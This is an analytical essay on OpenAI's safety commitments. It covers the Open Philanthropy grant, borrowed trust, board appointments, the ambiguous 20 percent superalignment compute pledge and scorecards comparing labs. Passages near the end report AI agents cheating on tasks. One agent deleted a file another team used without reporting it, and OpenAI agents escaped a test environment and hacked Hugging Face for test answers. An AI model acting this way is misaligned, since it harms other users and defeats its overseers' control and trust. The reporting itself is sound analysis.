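Much of this argument took place online among effective altruists, people who try to do the most good with their money and careers, many of whom have ties to Open Philanthropy. One of them, who was close to the funder, had reread messages from the time and discussed the grant with Karnofsky. This person put the chance that OpenAI needed the grant to get started at effectively 0 percent. They thought that without it, OpenAI would most likely have run short of money sooner, and so raised its next round and created its for-profit company before 2019.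 Other early donors might also have given more. They hoped the grant had slowed the acceleration of AI, and were quite skeptical that it had added to it.

Others answered that they had never imagined OpenAI wouldn't exist. They thought it would have had less money or would have had to accept worse terms from investors, and that either might have held it back. One of them compared frontier research to drawing balls from an urn. Suppose each experiment costs $1 million and has a 1 percent chance of producing a result that impresses large investors:

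- With $100 million, OpenAI can run 100 experiments and has about a 63 percent chance of at least one success.
- With $130 million, the chance rises to about 73 percent.
- With $1 billion, success is almost certain, and another $30 million makes practically no difference.

The numbers are invented, but they show where the two sides disagree. The person close to the funder pointed out that OpenAI's founding donors had committed up to $1 billion, which OpenAI could in theory have drawn on. But OpenAI never received most of that money, so the grant may have mattered more than this reply suggests. The better reply is that a laboratory can survive without a spectacular result. Investors often fund smaller milestones and a good story, so a shortage of money might only have led OpenAI to take a smaller investment earlier.

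The money may not have been the most important part of the grant. Several people thought the grant worked as a general endorsement, which made it more respectable for people worried about AI risk to take jobs at OpenAI. One supporter of the grant guessed that such people's work there had brought powerful AI closer by six months to three years, which would be a much larger effect than anything $30 million could buy. But the supporter didn't think the grant was the reason most of them had joined.

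Critics also say that the grant silenced opposition to OpenAI. They argue that Open Philanthropy's approval prevented a campaign by a community that might otherwise have denounced the company, and that many people who privately thought OpenAI harmful said little in public. This is probably partly true, but Yudkowsky was criticizing OpenAI openly by 2022. Treating the grant as part of a long plan by Altman also oversimplifies, since he didn't become chief executive until two years after OpenAI accepted it.

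The benefits are just as hard to measure. The person close to the funder said that Karnofsky had made room for safety and governance concerns and encouraged OpenAI's leaders to spend time on them. Someone else had heard of improvements that confidentiality agreements kept secret, so outsiders can't check whether they happened. In July 2023 one commenter cited the new compute pledge as a sign that the grant had been worthwhile. By that measure, the grant's success depends partly on whether OpenAI kept the pledge.

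Karnofsky assessed the grant in January 2023, ten months before the firing, on the Dwarkesh Podcast. He said the board seat was meant to last "a few years", so that Open Philanthropy could help with OpenAI's governance at a crucial early time. He agreed that faster progress in AI is bad, all else being equal, because it leaves less time to prepare. But he thought OpenAI had set some important precedents and was probably more interested in the risks than the company that would have existed in its place. He didn't count the grant among Open Philanthropy's better ones or its worse ones. That is a fairly modest claim for a grant that Open Philanthropy had justified by its chance of a very large impact.

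### Did OpenAI owe more candor in return?

The argument from inherited trust is roughly that people who worried about AI risk cared what Open Philanthropy thought, and OpenAI knew it. Open Philanthropy's support brought OpenAI recruits who might have stayed away and patience from people who might have campaigned against it. On this view, OpenAI owed these people more honesty about its conduct than it would have owed people who had never trusted it, or at least owed that honesty to the directors they had trusted.

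OpenAI clearly gained from its general reputation for good intentions. As thezvi points out, its founders recruited people, including Sutskever, partly by presenting themselves as the good guys. It's much less clear how much Open Philanthropy's grant added. Amodei and Christiano were already working at OpenAI when the grant was announced, and they may have attracted more researchers than any grant could. To strengthen this part of the argument, critics would need to find people who joined, or kept quiet, because of Open Philanthropy.

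Every chief executive has a duty to be candid with the board, so it would also be wrong for the head of xAI to hide a skipped safety review from xAI's directors. The trust OpenAI borrowed adds a duty only to people outside the board. By advertising Toner's emphasis on safety, OpenAI encouraged the public to believe that someone who cared about the danger was overseeing the company. If the board was missing important facts, that reassurance was misleading, and OpenAI was in a position to know it.

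This complaint is real but limited. It concerns what OpenAI hid from its overseers and has little bearing on how safe its products were. It is also much weaker after November 2023, because the firing was so public that nobody could still see Toner and McCauley as a reason to trust OpenAI. The complaint isn't unique to OpenAI either, since Anthropic, for example, also took money from investors who cared about safety.

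### Blaming the people who vouched

Some critics think Open Philanthropy deserves the blame. It chose OpenAI partly on the advice of people who worked there, published no review and didn't secure the board seat for a successor. In 2022, someone raised with Karnofsky the subject of OpenAI's non-disparagement agreements. He replied that he hadn't signed one and didn't know whether the company used them, and critics think he should have asked. Others go further and say the people who made the grant should never again have so much influence over such decisions.

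Much of the narrower criticism is fair, though some of it relies on hindsight. When the board fired Altman, people betting on the outcome thought he might well stay out, and if he had, the same critics might now be praising the grant for its foresight. A doctor who recommends a clinic and never visits it again is partly responsible for what happens to her patients, but her carelessness doesn't excuse the clinic for hiding its infections. Similarly, faulting Open Philanthropy doesn't make OpenAI less responsible.

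The objection is strongest against complaints about what OpenAI did openly. It published its plan for the capped-profit company, and anyone at Open Philanthropy who thought the plan betrayed the partnership could have said so. If allies knew what OpenAI was doing and kept supporting it, much of their disappointment is their own fault. They have a better case about the skipped review in India, because a director who had attended Altman's briefings had to hear about it from an employee.

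### Disappointed friends

Another objection is that former allies are bad judges. People who think a friend has used them tend to be angrier than a stranger would be over the same thing, and some of the anger at OpenAI sounds like this. A critic can guard against it by asking whether the complaint would make sense coming from someone who had never liked the company. A stranger would object to skipping a required safety review, but wouldn't care much that OpenAI had once seemed like one of the good guys.

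The people closest to the grant haven't been as vindictive as this objection predicts. Karnofsky had objected to the 2019 plan and was married to a founder of a competitor, yet he said in 2023 that he didn't accept that OpenAI was a negative force, though condemning it would have meant admitting that his own grant was a mistake. Toner and McCauley had more reason to be bitter, and they criticized Altman by name, but they asked governments to regulate all AI companies. That standard is based on the stakes and is no harder on OpenAI than on Google.

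Friendship can also make people too lenient. If OpenAI's allies were too lenient with it before 2023, some of their later harshness may only be a correction. It would be odd to discount their criticism because they were once close to the company, yet accept the praise they gave it at that time.

### Christiano joins the board

OpenAI has since found new people with a reputation for caring about safety. In August 2024 it appointed Zico Kolter, a machine learning professor at Carnegie Mellon University, to its board for his "expertise in AI safety and alignment" (OpenAI, 2024). In September 2026 Christiano, who had led alignment research at OpenAI until 2021 and had once shared a house with Karnofsky, joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation and its Safety and Security Committee. The OpenAI Foundation described him as "an independent voice on whether the industry's safeguards are adequate",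 though he attends the corporation's board meetings only as a non-voting observer.

About six weeks before the deadline, Christiano became the second outside director that the attorneys general had required. Critics saw the appointment as another attempt to borrow trust. *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical website that appeared that October, said the timing looked less like good governance than like a "PR move" during an uproar over OpenAI's safety protocols. The appointment may have been partly for appearances, but Christiano could still take the job seriously.

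Christiano (2026), in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, put the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI at 4 percent in the next year and 15 percent in the next three. He didn't think the industry, including OpenAI, was on track to reduce that risk to an acceptable level. He wrote that his joining was "not an endorsement or criticism" of OpenAI's safety practices in particular, and asked the world to judge every AI developer by "externally verifiable behavior and results".

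Open Philanthropy told its readers in 2017 that OpenAI's leaders seemed to share its values, but Christiano asked his readers not to draw that conclusion from his presence. If they take him at his word, his appointment earns OpenAI very little trust and adds little to what it owes the public.

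## What became of the 20 percent compute pledge

Christiano asked the world to judge AI developers by results that outsiders can verify. Of OpenAI's promises, the compute pledge should be the easiest to judge this way, because it has a number, a starting date and a period. In July 2023, OpenAI said that over four years it would dedicate 20 percent of the compute it had "secured to date" to the problem of aligning superintelligence.

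In the passages thezvi quotes from their article, Farrow and Marantz put the value of the promised compute at potentially more than a billion dollars, over seven times what donors gave OpenAI as a nonprofit. They also write that in the spring of 2023 Altman stopped talking about endowing a prize and began to argue for a team inside the company. OpenAI could take back compute more easily than money in a prize fund, because its managers keep control of chips the company already uses.

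People still disagree about whether OpenAI kept the pledge. The company has never published the amounts, and the pledge's wording allows different readings of what the 20 percent is a share of, how OpenAI should spread it over the four years, and who or what it is for.

### Twenty percent of what

The words "secured to date" limit the pledge to a fifth of the compute OpenAI had secured by mid-2023, however much it bought later. In a statement for the UK's AI Safety Summit that October, OpenAI (2023) specified "the compute we had secured by June 2023". The limit was public, and The Decoder reported at the time that OpenAI was giving 20 percent of "today's secured computing power" to the problem.

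It was easy to miss that the pledge covered only compute OpenAI had already secured. The South China Morning Post ran a headline about the mission using a fifth of OpenAI's compute power. Leike encouraged the same impression when he wrote on Twitter that "20% of compute is not a small amount", as quoted in AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023). He was more careful three weeks later, when he told the podcaster Daniel Filan that OpenAI was committing 20 percent of the compute "secured so far" (*Superalignment with Jan Leike*, Filan, 2023).

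"Secured" is vague too. It could mean only the chips OpenAI had running that summer, or it could include capacity it had contracted for but not yet received. If OpenAI had a lot of capacity on order, a fifth of the total would be far more than a fifth of what its researchers were then using.

### How growth changes the answer

The limit matters because AI companies' computing capacity grows so fast. Suppose, for illustration, that OpenAI has 100 units of capacity in the first year of the pledge, that this capacity triples every year, and that the company spends 1.5 percent of it on superintelligence alignment each year.

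| Year of the pledge | Total capacity | Spent on alignment (1.5 percent) | Spent so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 100 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Second | 300 | 4.5 | 6 |
| Third | 900 | 13.5 | 19.5 |
| Fourth | 2,700 | 40.5 | 60 |

Whether OpenAI has kept its promise then depends on how someone reads it:

- If OpenAI owes 20 units in total, it is half a unit short after three years and reaches the target within the first week of the fourth.
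- If it owes 20 units every year, it needs 80 and delivers 60. It also misses the target in each of the first three years.
- If it owes 20 percent of all its compute, as many readers thought, it needs 800 units and delivers 7.5 percent of them.

On these numbers, OpenAI could easily meet the easiest version of the pledge. Even at 1 percent, it would reach 20 units about three months into the fourth year. The result is more sensitive to how fast capacity grows. If capacity only doubled every year, 1.5 percent would produce 22.5 units over the four years, which is just enough, but 1 percent would produce only 15. The earlier example of two developers with 100,000 chips each avoided this problem because it held capacity fixed.

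OpenAI's wording doesn't support the 800-unit version, but choosing between 20 and 80 is harder. If a farmer dedicates a fifth of his barn to a food bank for the next four years, the food bank can use that space for all four years. If he dedicates a fifth of the grain in the barn over the next four years, the food bank gets that amount once, in installments. People in the AI industry use "compute" to mean either the machines or the work they do. A company usually secures machines, or the right to use them, so "secured" slightly favors the 80-unit version, but not enough to call anyone who prefers 20 dishonest.

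One of the sources who spoke to Kahn said there was never a clear metric, and that nobody told the team whether to expect 20 percent in each of the four years, 5 percent in each, or 1 or 2 percent for three years and the bulk of it in the last. In the illustration, that last schedule would mean 1 or 2 units a year for three years and then 14 to 17 units in the fourth.

Delay also makes the promise much easier to keep, because twenty units are a fifth of OpenAI's capacity in the first year and less than 1 percent of it in the fourth. But there is an innocent reason to wait. The Superalignment team planned to build an AI system that could do alignment research about as well as a person, and then run it on vast amounts of compute. Leike told Filan that he wanted this system mostly finished in three years, so the team might well have used the most chips in the fourth. A manager who was delaying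 for that reason would have explained it to the team.

### The team, the problem or safety in general

OpenAI said in the introduction to its July announcement that it was starting a new team and dedicating the compute "to this effort", which sounds like a promise to the team. Further down, it said it was dedicating the compute to the problem, called the team its "chief basic research bet", and added that it expected "many teams to contribute".

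In its October statement, OpenAI came closer to promising the compute to the team. It described its investment in "a new team called Superalignment", said that it planned to dedicate the compute "to this effort", and in the next sentence said what "the team" would share. Leike gave both versions in one sentence, telling Filan that the compute would go "to this effort, or to the effort of aligning superintelligence".

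The most reasonable reading is that OpenAI promised the compute to the problem of controlling AI much smarter than people, and led people to expect that the new team would use most of it. If another group at OpenAI had used three quarters of the compute for serious work on that problem, the team might have been disappointed, but OpenAI would have kept its word.

The announcement gives much less support to the idea that any safety work counts toward the pledge. OpenAI wrote that the new team's work was "in addition to existing work" on the safety of current models like ChatGPT and on risks such as misuse, disinformation and bias. Using computing power to stop ChatGPT from giving out bomb recipes is worthwhile, but it belongs to that existing work and not to what the company announced.

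The announcement was also a job advertisement. OpenAI told machine learning researchers who had never worked on alignment that "this is your time to make the switch!" and asked them to apply. Anyone who changed careers because of that post had good reason to care how much computing power they would have.

### What the team received

Kahn spoke to half a dozen people familiar with the team's work, and all of them said it never received anything close to 20 percent of the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023. OpenAI researchers can request extra "flex" compute when a new project comes up between the quarterly budget meetings. The sources said that executives routinely turned down the team's flex requests. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, told the team about the refusals, and Murati and others took part in the decisions. McGrew, Murati and OpenAI did not reply to Kahn's requests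 for comment.

Even so, in December 2023 the team published experiments in which a weaker AI model supervised a stronger one. This is a small-scale version of the problem people would face in supervising a superintelligent system. But one source said the shortage of chips had held back the team's more ambitious ideas.

Kahn's sources disagreed about when the team's compute problems began. Five said the problems grew worse after November 2023, when Sutskever voted to remove Altman, who then returned. Sutskever never came back to work, and the team lost the only member with enough influence to win arguments about its budget. Another source said the team had been short of compute from the start. If the five are right, the main cause may have been a falling-out among executives, and OpenAI may have meant what it announced in July. The other account fits better with OpenAI having announced the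 pledge without budgeting for it.

Leike's public complaint was milder than the anonymous ones. When he resigned, he wrote that his team had struggled for compute and had been "sailing against the wind" for some months, but he didn't accuse OpenAI of breaking the pledge. He said he had long disagreed with its leaders about the company's core priorities, until they "reached a breaking point", as Goldman and Kahn (2024) reported in *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety*. Sutskever, who had left a few days earlier, was much kinder, writing that he was confident OpenAI would build AGI that was "both safe and beneficial". The team still had about 25 members when the company disbanded it.

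Four sources told Farrow and Marantz that the team received 1 to 2 percent of the company's compute, a figure missing from Kahn's article. A researcher on the team told them that most of it was on "the oldest cluster with the worst chips", as thezvi quotes the article. If the sources were counting chips, their figure overstates the team's share of computing power. An old chip might do a third of the work of a new one, so 1.5 percent of the chips would do only about 0.5 percent of the work. OpenAI disputes that it kept better hardware for profitable uses, but the quoted passages contain no similar denial of the 1 to 2 percent figure.

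This is fairly good evidence about the team. Two groups of reporters heard much the same story two years apart, and Leike confirmed part of it under his own name, although some of the same people may have spoken to both groups. It is weaker evidence about the pledge, because it covers one team for ten months. In the illustration, a team with 1.5 percent gets 1.5 units in the first year. If the pledge meant 20 units a year, OpenAI clearly fell short, unless other teams were doing a lot of the same work. If it meant 20 units over four years, OpenAI was behind an even pace of 5 units a year but still had time to catch up. Nobody outside OpenAI knows what share superintelligence alignment has received since May 2024.

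In Farrow and Marantz's account, Murati told Leike that the commitment had never been realistic. But twenty units spread over four years of rapid growth would have been realistic, because OpenAI could have waited until the last year, when they would take up less than 1 percent of its capacity. Her remark makes more sense if she had a much bigger commitment in mind, such as a fifth of the 2023 chips at once or a fifth of everything. So if the account is accurate, one of OpenAI's most senior executives probably didn't hold the narrow reading that now protects the company best.

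Leike's description of the pledge as a retention tool supports the same conclusion. Researchers with offers from competitors presumably stayed because they expected to get a lot of chips soon, and are unlikely to have stayed for 1 percent of OpenAI's compute in 2027.

### What OpenAI told five senators

On July 22, 2024, Senators Brian Schatz, Ben Ray Luján, Peter Welch, Mark Warner and Angus King sent Altman a letter with twelve questions (Office of Senator Schatz, 2024). They first asked whether OpenAI planned to honor its commitment to dedicate 20 percent of its computing resources "to research on AI safety". They wanted to know what steps it was taking to do so or, if it did not plan to, what the actual percentage was.

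The senators asked a good question but misstated the pledge. They left out that it covered only compute secured by 2023, which made it sound bigger than it was. They also replaced superintelligence alignment with AI safety, which would make the pledge much easier to keep.

Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied nine days later that the company would continue to uphold its promise, NDTV (2024) reported. His letter described a commitment to allocate at least 20 percent of the computing resources OpenAI "had secured" to AI safety over multiple years. He wrote that the commitment had always been meant for safety efforts across the company, not for one team. He gave the senators no percentage or schedule.

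Kwon was right that OpenAI hadn't reserved the compute for one team, since it had written in 2023 that many teams would contribute. The company had also described its safety work this way before the senators wrote. During the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, it said that the work "has always happened across OpenAI" and that its investment would only increase.

The rest of his answer is harder to defend. In 2023 OpenAI had promised compute for superintelligence alignment and described the safety of current products as separate, existing work. By 2024 it was counting both toward the pledge. "Four years" had also become "a multi-year period", which has no end date. Kwon represented the company that had written the pledge and could have corrected the senators in a sentence, even if he was only using their terms.

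Altman then made things more confusing. He posted on August 1 that OpenAI was committed, "as we said last july", to putting at least a fifth of its computing resources into safety work "across the entire company". His post left out the pledge's limit to compute secured by 2023. Taken literally, it commits OpenAI to using a fifth of all its compute for safety, or 800 units in the illustration. He was probably writing quickly, but his paraphrase made the pledge up to forty times larger, so he shares the blame with readers who misunderstood it.

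### Stein-Perlman's rebuttal and correction

Zach Stein-Perlman, a critic who tracks AI companies' safety commitments, called OpenAI's answer gaslighting. As far as he knew, everyone, including people at OpenAI, had understood the compute to be for the Superalignment team. He admitted that he couldn't find a fully explicit statement saying so from the company or its leaders. The October 2023 statement for the UK summit probably comes closest.

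He later reread the text and corrected himself, accepting that OpenAI had promised the compute for superintelligence alignment, not for the team. This weakens the most common version of the accusation, that OpenAI promised the 20 percent to the team. Kahn and the New Yorker reporters also described the pledge that way.

He kept the rest of his criticism. In his view, neither making current models behave well after their initial training nor most of the near-term work of OpenAI's other safety teams counts as superintelligence alignment. He also thought the company had violated the spirit of the pledge by refusing the team compute without a plan for when it would come, even if the literal wording required nothing until 2027. He said the reason for the refusal was not that other safety projects needed the chips, which would have been OpenAI's best excuse.

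His point about confusion is strong. Most people thought OpenAI had promised 20 percent of its compute, without a cutoff date. If a company notices that its announcement has misled most readers in its favor and doesn't correct them, it becomes partly responsible for what they believe. OpenAI had a good opportunity to correct them when five senators asked about the pledge.

### The pledge is still running

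The four years end in July 2027. As of December 2026, OpenAI has about seven months left, so nobody can yet show that it has broken a promise to deliver 20 units in total. People who write that the company "never delivered" are relying on the yearly version of the pledge or on a promise to the team, or they are predicting what OpenAI will do.

The reason for the pledge still stands. Writing as OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026) said in *An Alien Mind* that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed for much longer. The company can hardly argue, then, that it no longer needs to spend the compute.

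OpenAI also set itself the goal of solving the core technical problems of superintelligence alignment by the same date. Missing this goal wouldn't break a promise, since the announcement warned that success wasn't guaranteed. But when Filan asked what would happen if the team fell short, Leike answered, "we have to tell the public that we haven't achieved our goal". Leike has left and the team no longer exists, but OpenAI should still tell the public in July 2027 if it has fallen short. That would be the natural time to publish the compute figures too.

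OpenAI doesn't appear to have published any figure in 2025 or 2026 for the share of its compute that goes to alignment. It did publish a different 20 percent figure, which is easy to mistake for the pledge. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a system that monitors its models for dangerous behavior while they train and run inside the company. Detectors check the model's internal activity at every step and pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators. The company estimated that this monitoring uses roughly 20 percent as much compute as the inference (running a model, as opposed to training it) being monitored.

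The 20 percent figure for OpenAI's new safety monitoring is a share of the compute being monitored. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*, the company didn't say how much of its total compute it monitors. If it monitored a tenth, the system would use about 2 percent of the total.

August 2026 falls in the fourth year of the pledge, when OpenAI has 2,700 units in the illustration. Monitoring only 100 of them would use 20 units, which would fulfill the whole pledge in one year if any safety work counts and OpenAI owes only 20 units in total. OpenAI would need that monitoring anyway to keep its models from breaking into other people's computers. OpenAI can defend each of these generous readings separately, but together they would let a growing company keep the pledge by accident. Nobody would have announced such a pledge as a major commitment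 or stayed in a job because of it.

Some newer evidence supports OpenAI's defenders. The company paused some training for two weeks that summer and delayed its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, or training by trial and reward, until it had better evidence that its models were aligned. It also gave priority to safety and alignment work while moving its research onto more secure systems. In 2024 Kahn's sources had described executives turning down the alignment team's requests, so this is a real change, at least in emergencies. Pachocki also wrote that OpenAI invests heavily in several approaches to alignment, which is consistent with roon's claim that alignment is one of the company's most compute-rich programs, though neither gave a number.

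### What OpenAI could publish

OpenAI could settle most of this by publishing a short table. It would need to state how much compute it counted as secured in mid-2023 and whether that included capacity on order. It would also need to give the compute it has used each year since on superintelligence alignment alone, in a unit that accounts for differences between old and new chips, and list the projects it counted. If the total is still short of the pledge, it could add a schedule for the rest.

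If OpenAI worried that competitors would learn too much, it could publish every figure as a percentage of the 2023 amount, without revealing how many chips it has. A competitor would learn almost nothing about OpenAI's current plans from a statement like "By December 2026 we had spent 14 percent of our mid-2023 compute on this problem."

Outsiders could check the figures. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced that Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire would work on site to evaluate its models' alignment, its safeguards and its monitoring. Any of them could presumably compare a compute ledger with the company's internal records, if OpenAI agreed to add that to their work.

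Deciding which projects count would be the hardest part. Pachocki thinks progress on alignment has generally been tied to progress in AI as a whole. His examples include training models on human feedback, which made AI assistants both better behaved and much more useful. OpenAI now wants to build an automated AI researcher and use it to work on alignment. Some of that project's computing would surely fit the 2023 plan to build an automated alignment researcher. But the same system could also make OpenAI's next model more powerful. The company could report a low figure that covers only work done mainly for alignment, and a high one that includes work with both purposes. If even the high figure fell short of the pledge, that would settle the dispute.

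### How much the ambiguity excuses

The nonprofit's mission is too broad to measure, and applying the stop-and-assist clause requires guessing who will build AGI first. Checking the compute pledge takes only a few numbers, which OpenAI almost certainly has, since its managers divide up the chips every quarter. Outsiders can't check it today because OpenAI hasn't published those numbers, which is much harder to excuse than being unable to measure something.

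The pledge's ambiguity does excuse OpenAI from some criticism. Critics shouldn't accuse it of failing to spend 20 percent of all its compute on alignment, because it never promised to. They also shouldn't assume that only the Superalignment team's compute went to the problem. And until July 2027, they can't rule out that OpenAI will fulfill the least demanding reading of the pledge.

Even if the pledge allowed OpenAI to deliver most of the compute late, that doesn't excuse how it treated the team. Suppose an uncle tells his niece that he'll put a fifth of his savings toward her four-year degree. She enrolls, and in the first year he turns down most of her requests for money and won't say when any is coming. When she complains, he tells her it was never realistic. She drops out. He may still be planning to write a large check in the fourth year, and nothing he said rules that out, but she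 already has a fair complaint, because she planned around his promise and he could have told her what it meant.

OpenAI also chose the words. Courts often read an unclear contract against the side that drafted it, partly because that side could have been clearer and shouldn't profit from the confusion. The same rule seems fair here, although Leike and Sutskever, who are among the people with the strongest complaints, wrote the announcement. They share responsibility for its vagueness, but the researchers who joined or stayed because of the announcement don't.

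A developer that gave the same small share of its compute to alignment but had promised nothing would not face this complaint, so the pledge does justify an additional charge against OpenAI. The present evidence supports the charge that OpenAI encouraged researchers to expect far more computing than they got, gave them no schedule, and later described the commitment to the Senate in looser terms than it had used to recruit them. The more serious charge, that it benefited from a billion-dollar promise and never kept it, depends on figures that only OpenAI has. If it hasn't published them by the end of July 2027, people will be entitled to assume that they are unfavorable.

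## Applying the same test to Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

The extra criticism of OpenAI over compute depends on comparing it with a developer that behaved the same way but promised nothing. The companies people usually compare with OpenAI don't fit that description, because they have all made public promises about safety.

In July 2023 seven AI companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, and nine more companies signed later. Among other things, they agreed to test powerful models for dangerous abilities, protect them from theft and report publicly on what they can do. At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, developers promised to publish safety frameworks, which are documents explaining how a company will evaluate and manage severe risks. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, list the White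 House signatories. The rest of this table comes from the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which describes the companies as they stood in June 2026:

| | White House, 2023 | Seoul, 2024 | Safety framework | Legal form |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Signed | Signed | Published, partly in practice | Public benefit corporation under a nonprofit's control |
| Anthropic | Signed | Signed | Published, mostly in practice | Public benefit corporation, with a trust that can choose directors |
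| Google DeepMind | Signed, as Google | Signed | Published, partly in practice | Part of Google, an ordinary for-profit company |
| Meta | Signed | Signed | Published, mostly in practice | Ordinary for-profit company |
| xAI | Did not sign | Signed | Published, partly in practice | For-profit company that gave up benefit status in 2024, now owned by SpaceX |

xAI was about four months old when the first companies signed at the White House, which is a fair excuse for missing that date. It's a weaker excuse for never joining, since Apple signed a year later. Meta and xAI have also promised less than the others since then. Meta declined to sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

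DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud, both Chinese, come closest to having stayed silent, since they signed neither set of commitments and have published no framework. Mistral, a French company, and Z.ai, a Chinese one, both signed at Seoul, but two years later neither had published the framework it promised. That is a clearer breach than anything critics have proved about OpenAI's compute, though it probably matters less, because neither company makes the most powerful models.

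OpenAI differs from its competitors mainly in the kind of promise it made. The White House and Seoul commitments were roughly the same for every signatory, and a careful company would do much of what they require anyway. OpenAI also promised to keep its nonprofit in charge, give way to a safer project and set aside a fifth of its 2023 compute, each of which could have required a major sacrifice. Google, Meta and xAI promised nothing comparable, but Anthropic did in one important respect.

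### xAI's 13 months as a benefit corporation

xAI, Musk's company, also once had a public purpose in its founding documents. It registered in Nevada in March 2023 as an ordinary company and became a benefit corporation a month later, with the purpose of creating "a material positive impact on society and the environment". In May 2024 it ended that status without announcing the change. According to the Future of Life Institute, it nevertheless described itself in court as a Nevada benefit corporation from November 2024, when it sued OpenAI, until at least May 2025.

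This was a much smaller broken promise than ending nonprofit control of OpenAI would have been. xAI wasn't a charity, and few people can have changed their plans because of a status that lasted 13 months. The lack of candor is harder to excuse, even if it began as a lawyer's oversight. xAI was suing a competitor it accused of abandoning a public mission, and it should have told the court that it had dropped its own.

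### What the scorecards measure

If promises are left aside, the next thing to compare is conduct, and researchers have measured it in several quite different ways.

Wang and colleagues asked whether companies had kept their White House commitments. They divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company pays outsiders to report flaws, and scored 16 companies on each. Two researchers scored every company independently, and the whole team settled any disagreements. The team counted only what the companies themselves had published by the end of 2024.

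The Future of Life Institute asked more broadly how responsibly nine companies develop and deploy AI. Seven outside experts graded them on 37 indicators in six areas, using evidence available up to June 3, 2026. They judged each company against a written standard, so every company could in principle have earned an A. One area is existential safety, meaning preparation for AI that matches or exceeds human abilities.

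| | White House commitments kept | Overall safety grade | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 83.3 percent | C | D+ |
| Anthropic | 80.0 percent | C+ | D+ |
| Google | 76.7 percent | C | D |
| Meta | 66.7 percent | D+ | F |
| xAI | Did not sign | F | F |

The White House scores count against the view that OpenAI is unusually bad at keeping its word. It had the best record of the 16 companies on the promises that all the large American developers except xAI made together. Its lead over Anthropic means little, because it is one indicator out of 30 and the two scorers initially disagreed on almost a quarter of their judgments. Its five-indicator lead over Meta is more convincing.

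These scores partly depend on what companies publish, so a company that protects its models well but publishes nothing about it gets no credit. The researchers also gave credit for a helpful step even if the company did something else that undercut it. Meta, for instance, earned the point for protecting children by working with child-safety organizations, although the encryption on its platforms prevents it from detecting some abuse.

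One of the five points that OpenAI missed was for showing that it gave its trust and safety teams adequate resources or real authority. Leike complained of a similar lack of support for the Superalignment team, but Anthropic and Meta did not earn the point either. Only Google and Inflection, a smaller developer, earned it.

The Future of Life Institute's grades are less favorable to OpenAI, which fell to a C from a C+ the previous winter. OpenAI still did much better than xAI, where the reviewers found no evidence of a meaningful safety team. Besides conduct, the grades give companies credit for signing the Seoul commitments and for their legal structure, and the reviewers criticized several companies for weakening earlier pledges. A critic who cites OpenAI's C and then adds its broken promises as a separate charge is partly counting the same thing twice.

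Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* does not take promises into account. One of its tests measures how often AI agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks. Faisal (2026) writes in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* that each model faces 25 scenarios in 11 simulated environments, and the testers run each version five times. In one scenario, an agent had to free up storage shared by several teams. It deleted a large file that another team was still using and didn't report the deletion.

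OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8 percent of runs, the lowest rate of the 20 models tested, and Google's Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0 percent. According to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 each cheated in 4.1 percent, xAI's Grok 4.7 in 50.9 percent and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8 percent.

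Differences that large between OpenAI and xAI are hard to dismiss. But Gray Swan tested models, and a model's behavior is only indirect evidence of how careful its developer is. Google made one of the better models in the test and also the worst. Results also change with the task and the generation of models, so someone who picked a single test could make either OpenAI or Anthropic look more honest. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reported in July 2026 that three OpenAI models cheated in 11.4 to 14.1 percent of runs in the UK AI Security Institute's cybersecurity tests. Two Anthropic models cheated in 7.8 and 9.1 percent.

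The most serious known case of this kind of cheating also involved OpenAI. In July 2026, a group of its agents broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, to look for the answers to a cybersecurity test. A low average rate of cheating is reassuring about everyday use, but one failure this serious can matter more than hundreds of minor ones.

On the whole, the evidence puts OpenAI close to Anthropic and Google and well ahead of xAI, which promised the least. Meta usually comes in between.

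### Anthropic's promises

Anthropic is the best test of whether OpenAI's critics are consistent, because much of their criticism could apply to it too. Its legal purpose is the "responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI for the long-term benefit of humanity", and it has published detailed safety commitments. It also inherited trust from early investors known for worrying about AI risk, including Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, and Dustin Moskovitz, the Facebook co-founder whose fortune funded Open Philanthropy.

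Anthropic created a Long-Term Benefit Trust rather than putting a charity in charge. The trust's five members have no financial stake in the company, and they can choose and remove a growing share of its directors, eventually a majority. A large enough majority of stockholders can change these arrangements. Critics doubt that the trust has much practical influence and note that an unpublished agreement with investors may limit what its directors can do. Defenders reply that the trust does have the legal power to appoint a majority. Outsiders had similar doubts about OpenAI's nonprofit until November 2023, when its board used its power and then lost most of its members.

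Anthropic's critics also accuse it of breaking a private promise. They say Amodei gave early investors and recruits the impression that Anthropic would build powerful models for safety research but wouldn't push the frontier of what AI could do, releasing a model only after a competitor had released one about as capable. Moskovitz apparently understood this as a commitment, and so did others who spoke with Amodei. In March 2024 Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus, which it described as advancing the frontier, and its later models have routinely advanced it further. Some employees replied that Anthropic had never made an explicit commitment and had only followed this strategy for a time.

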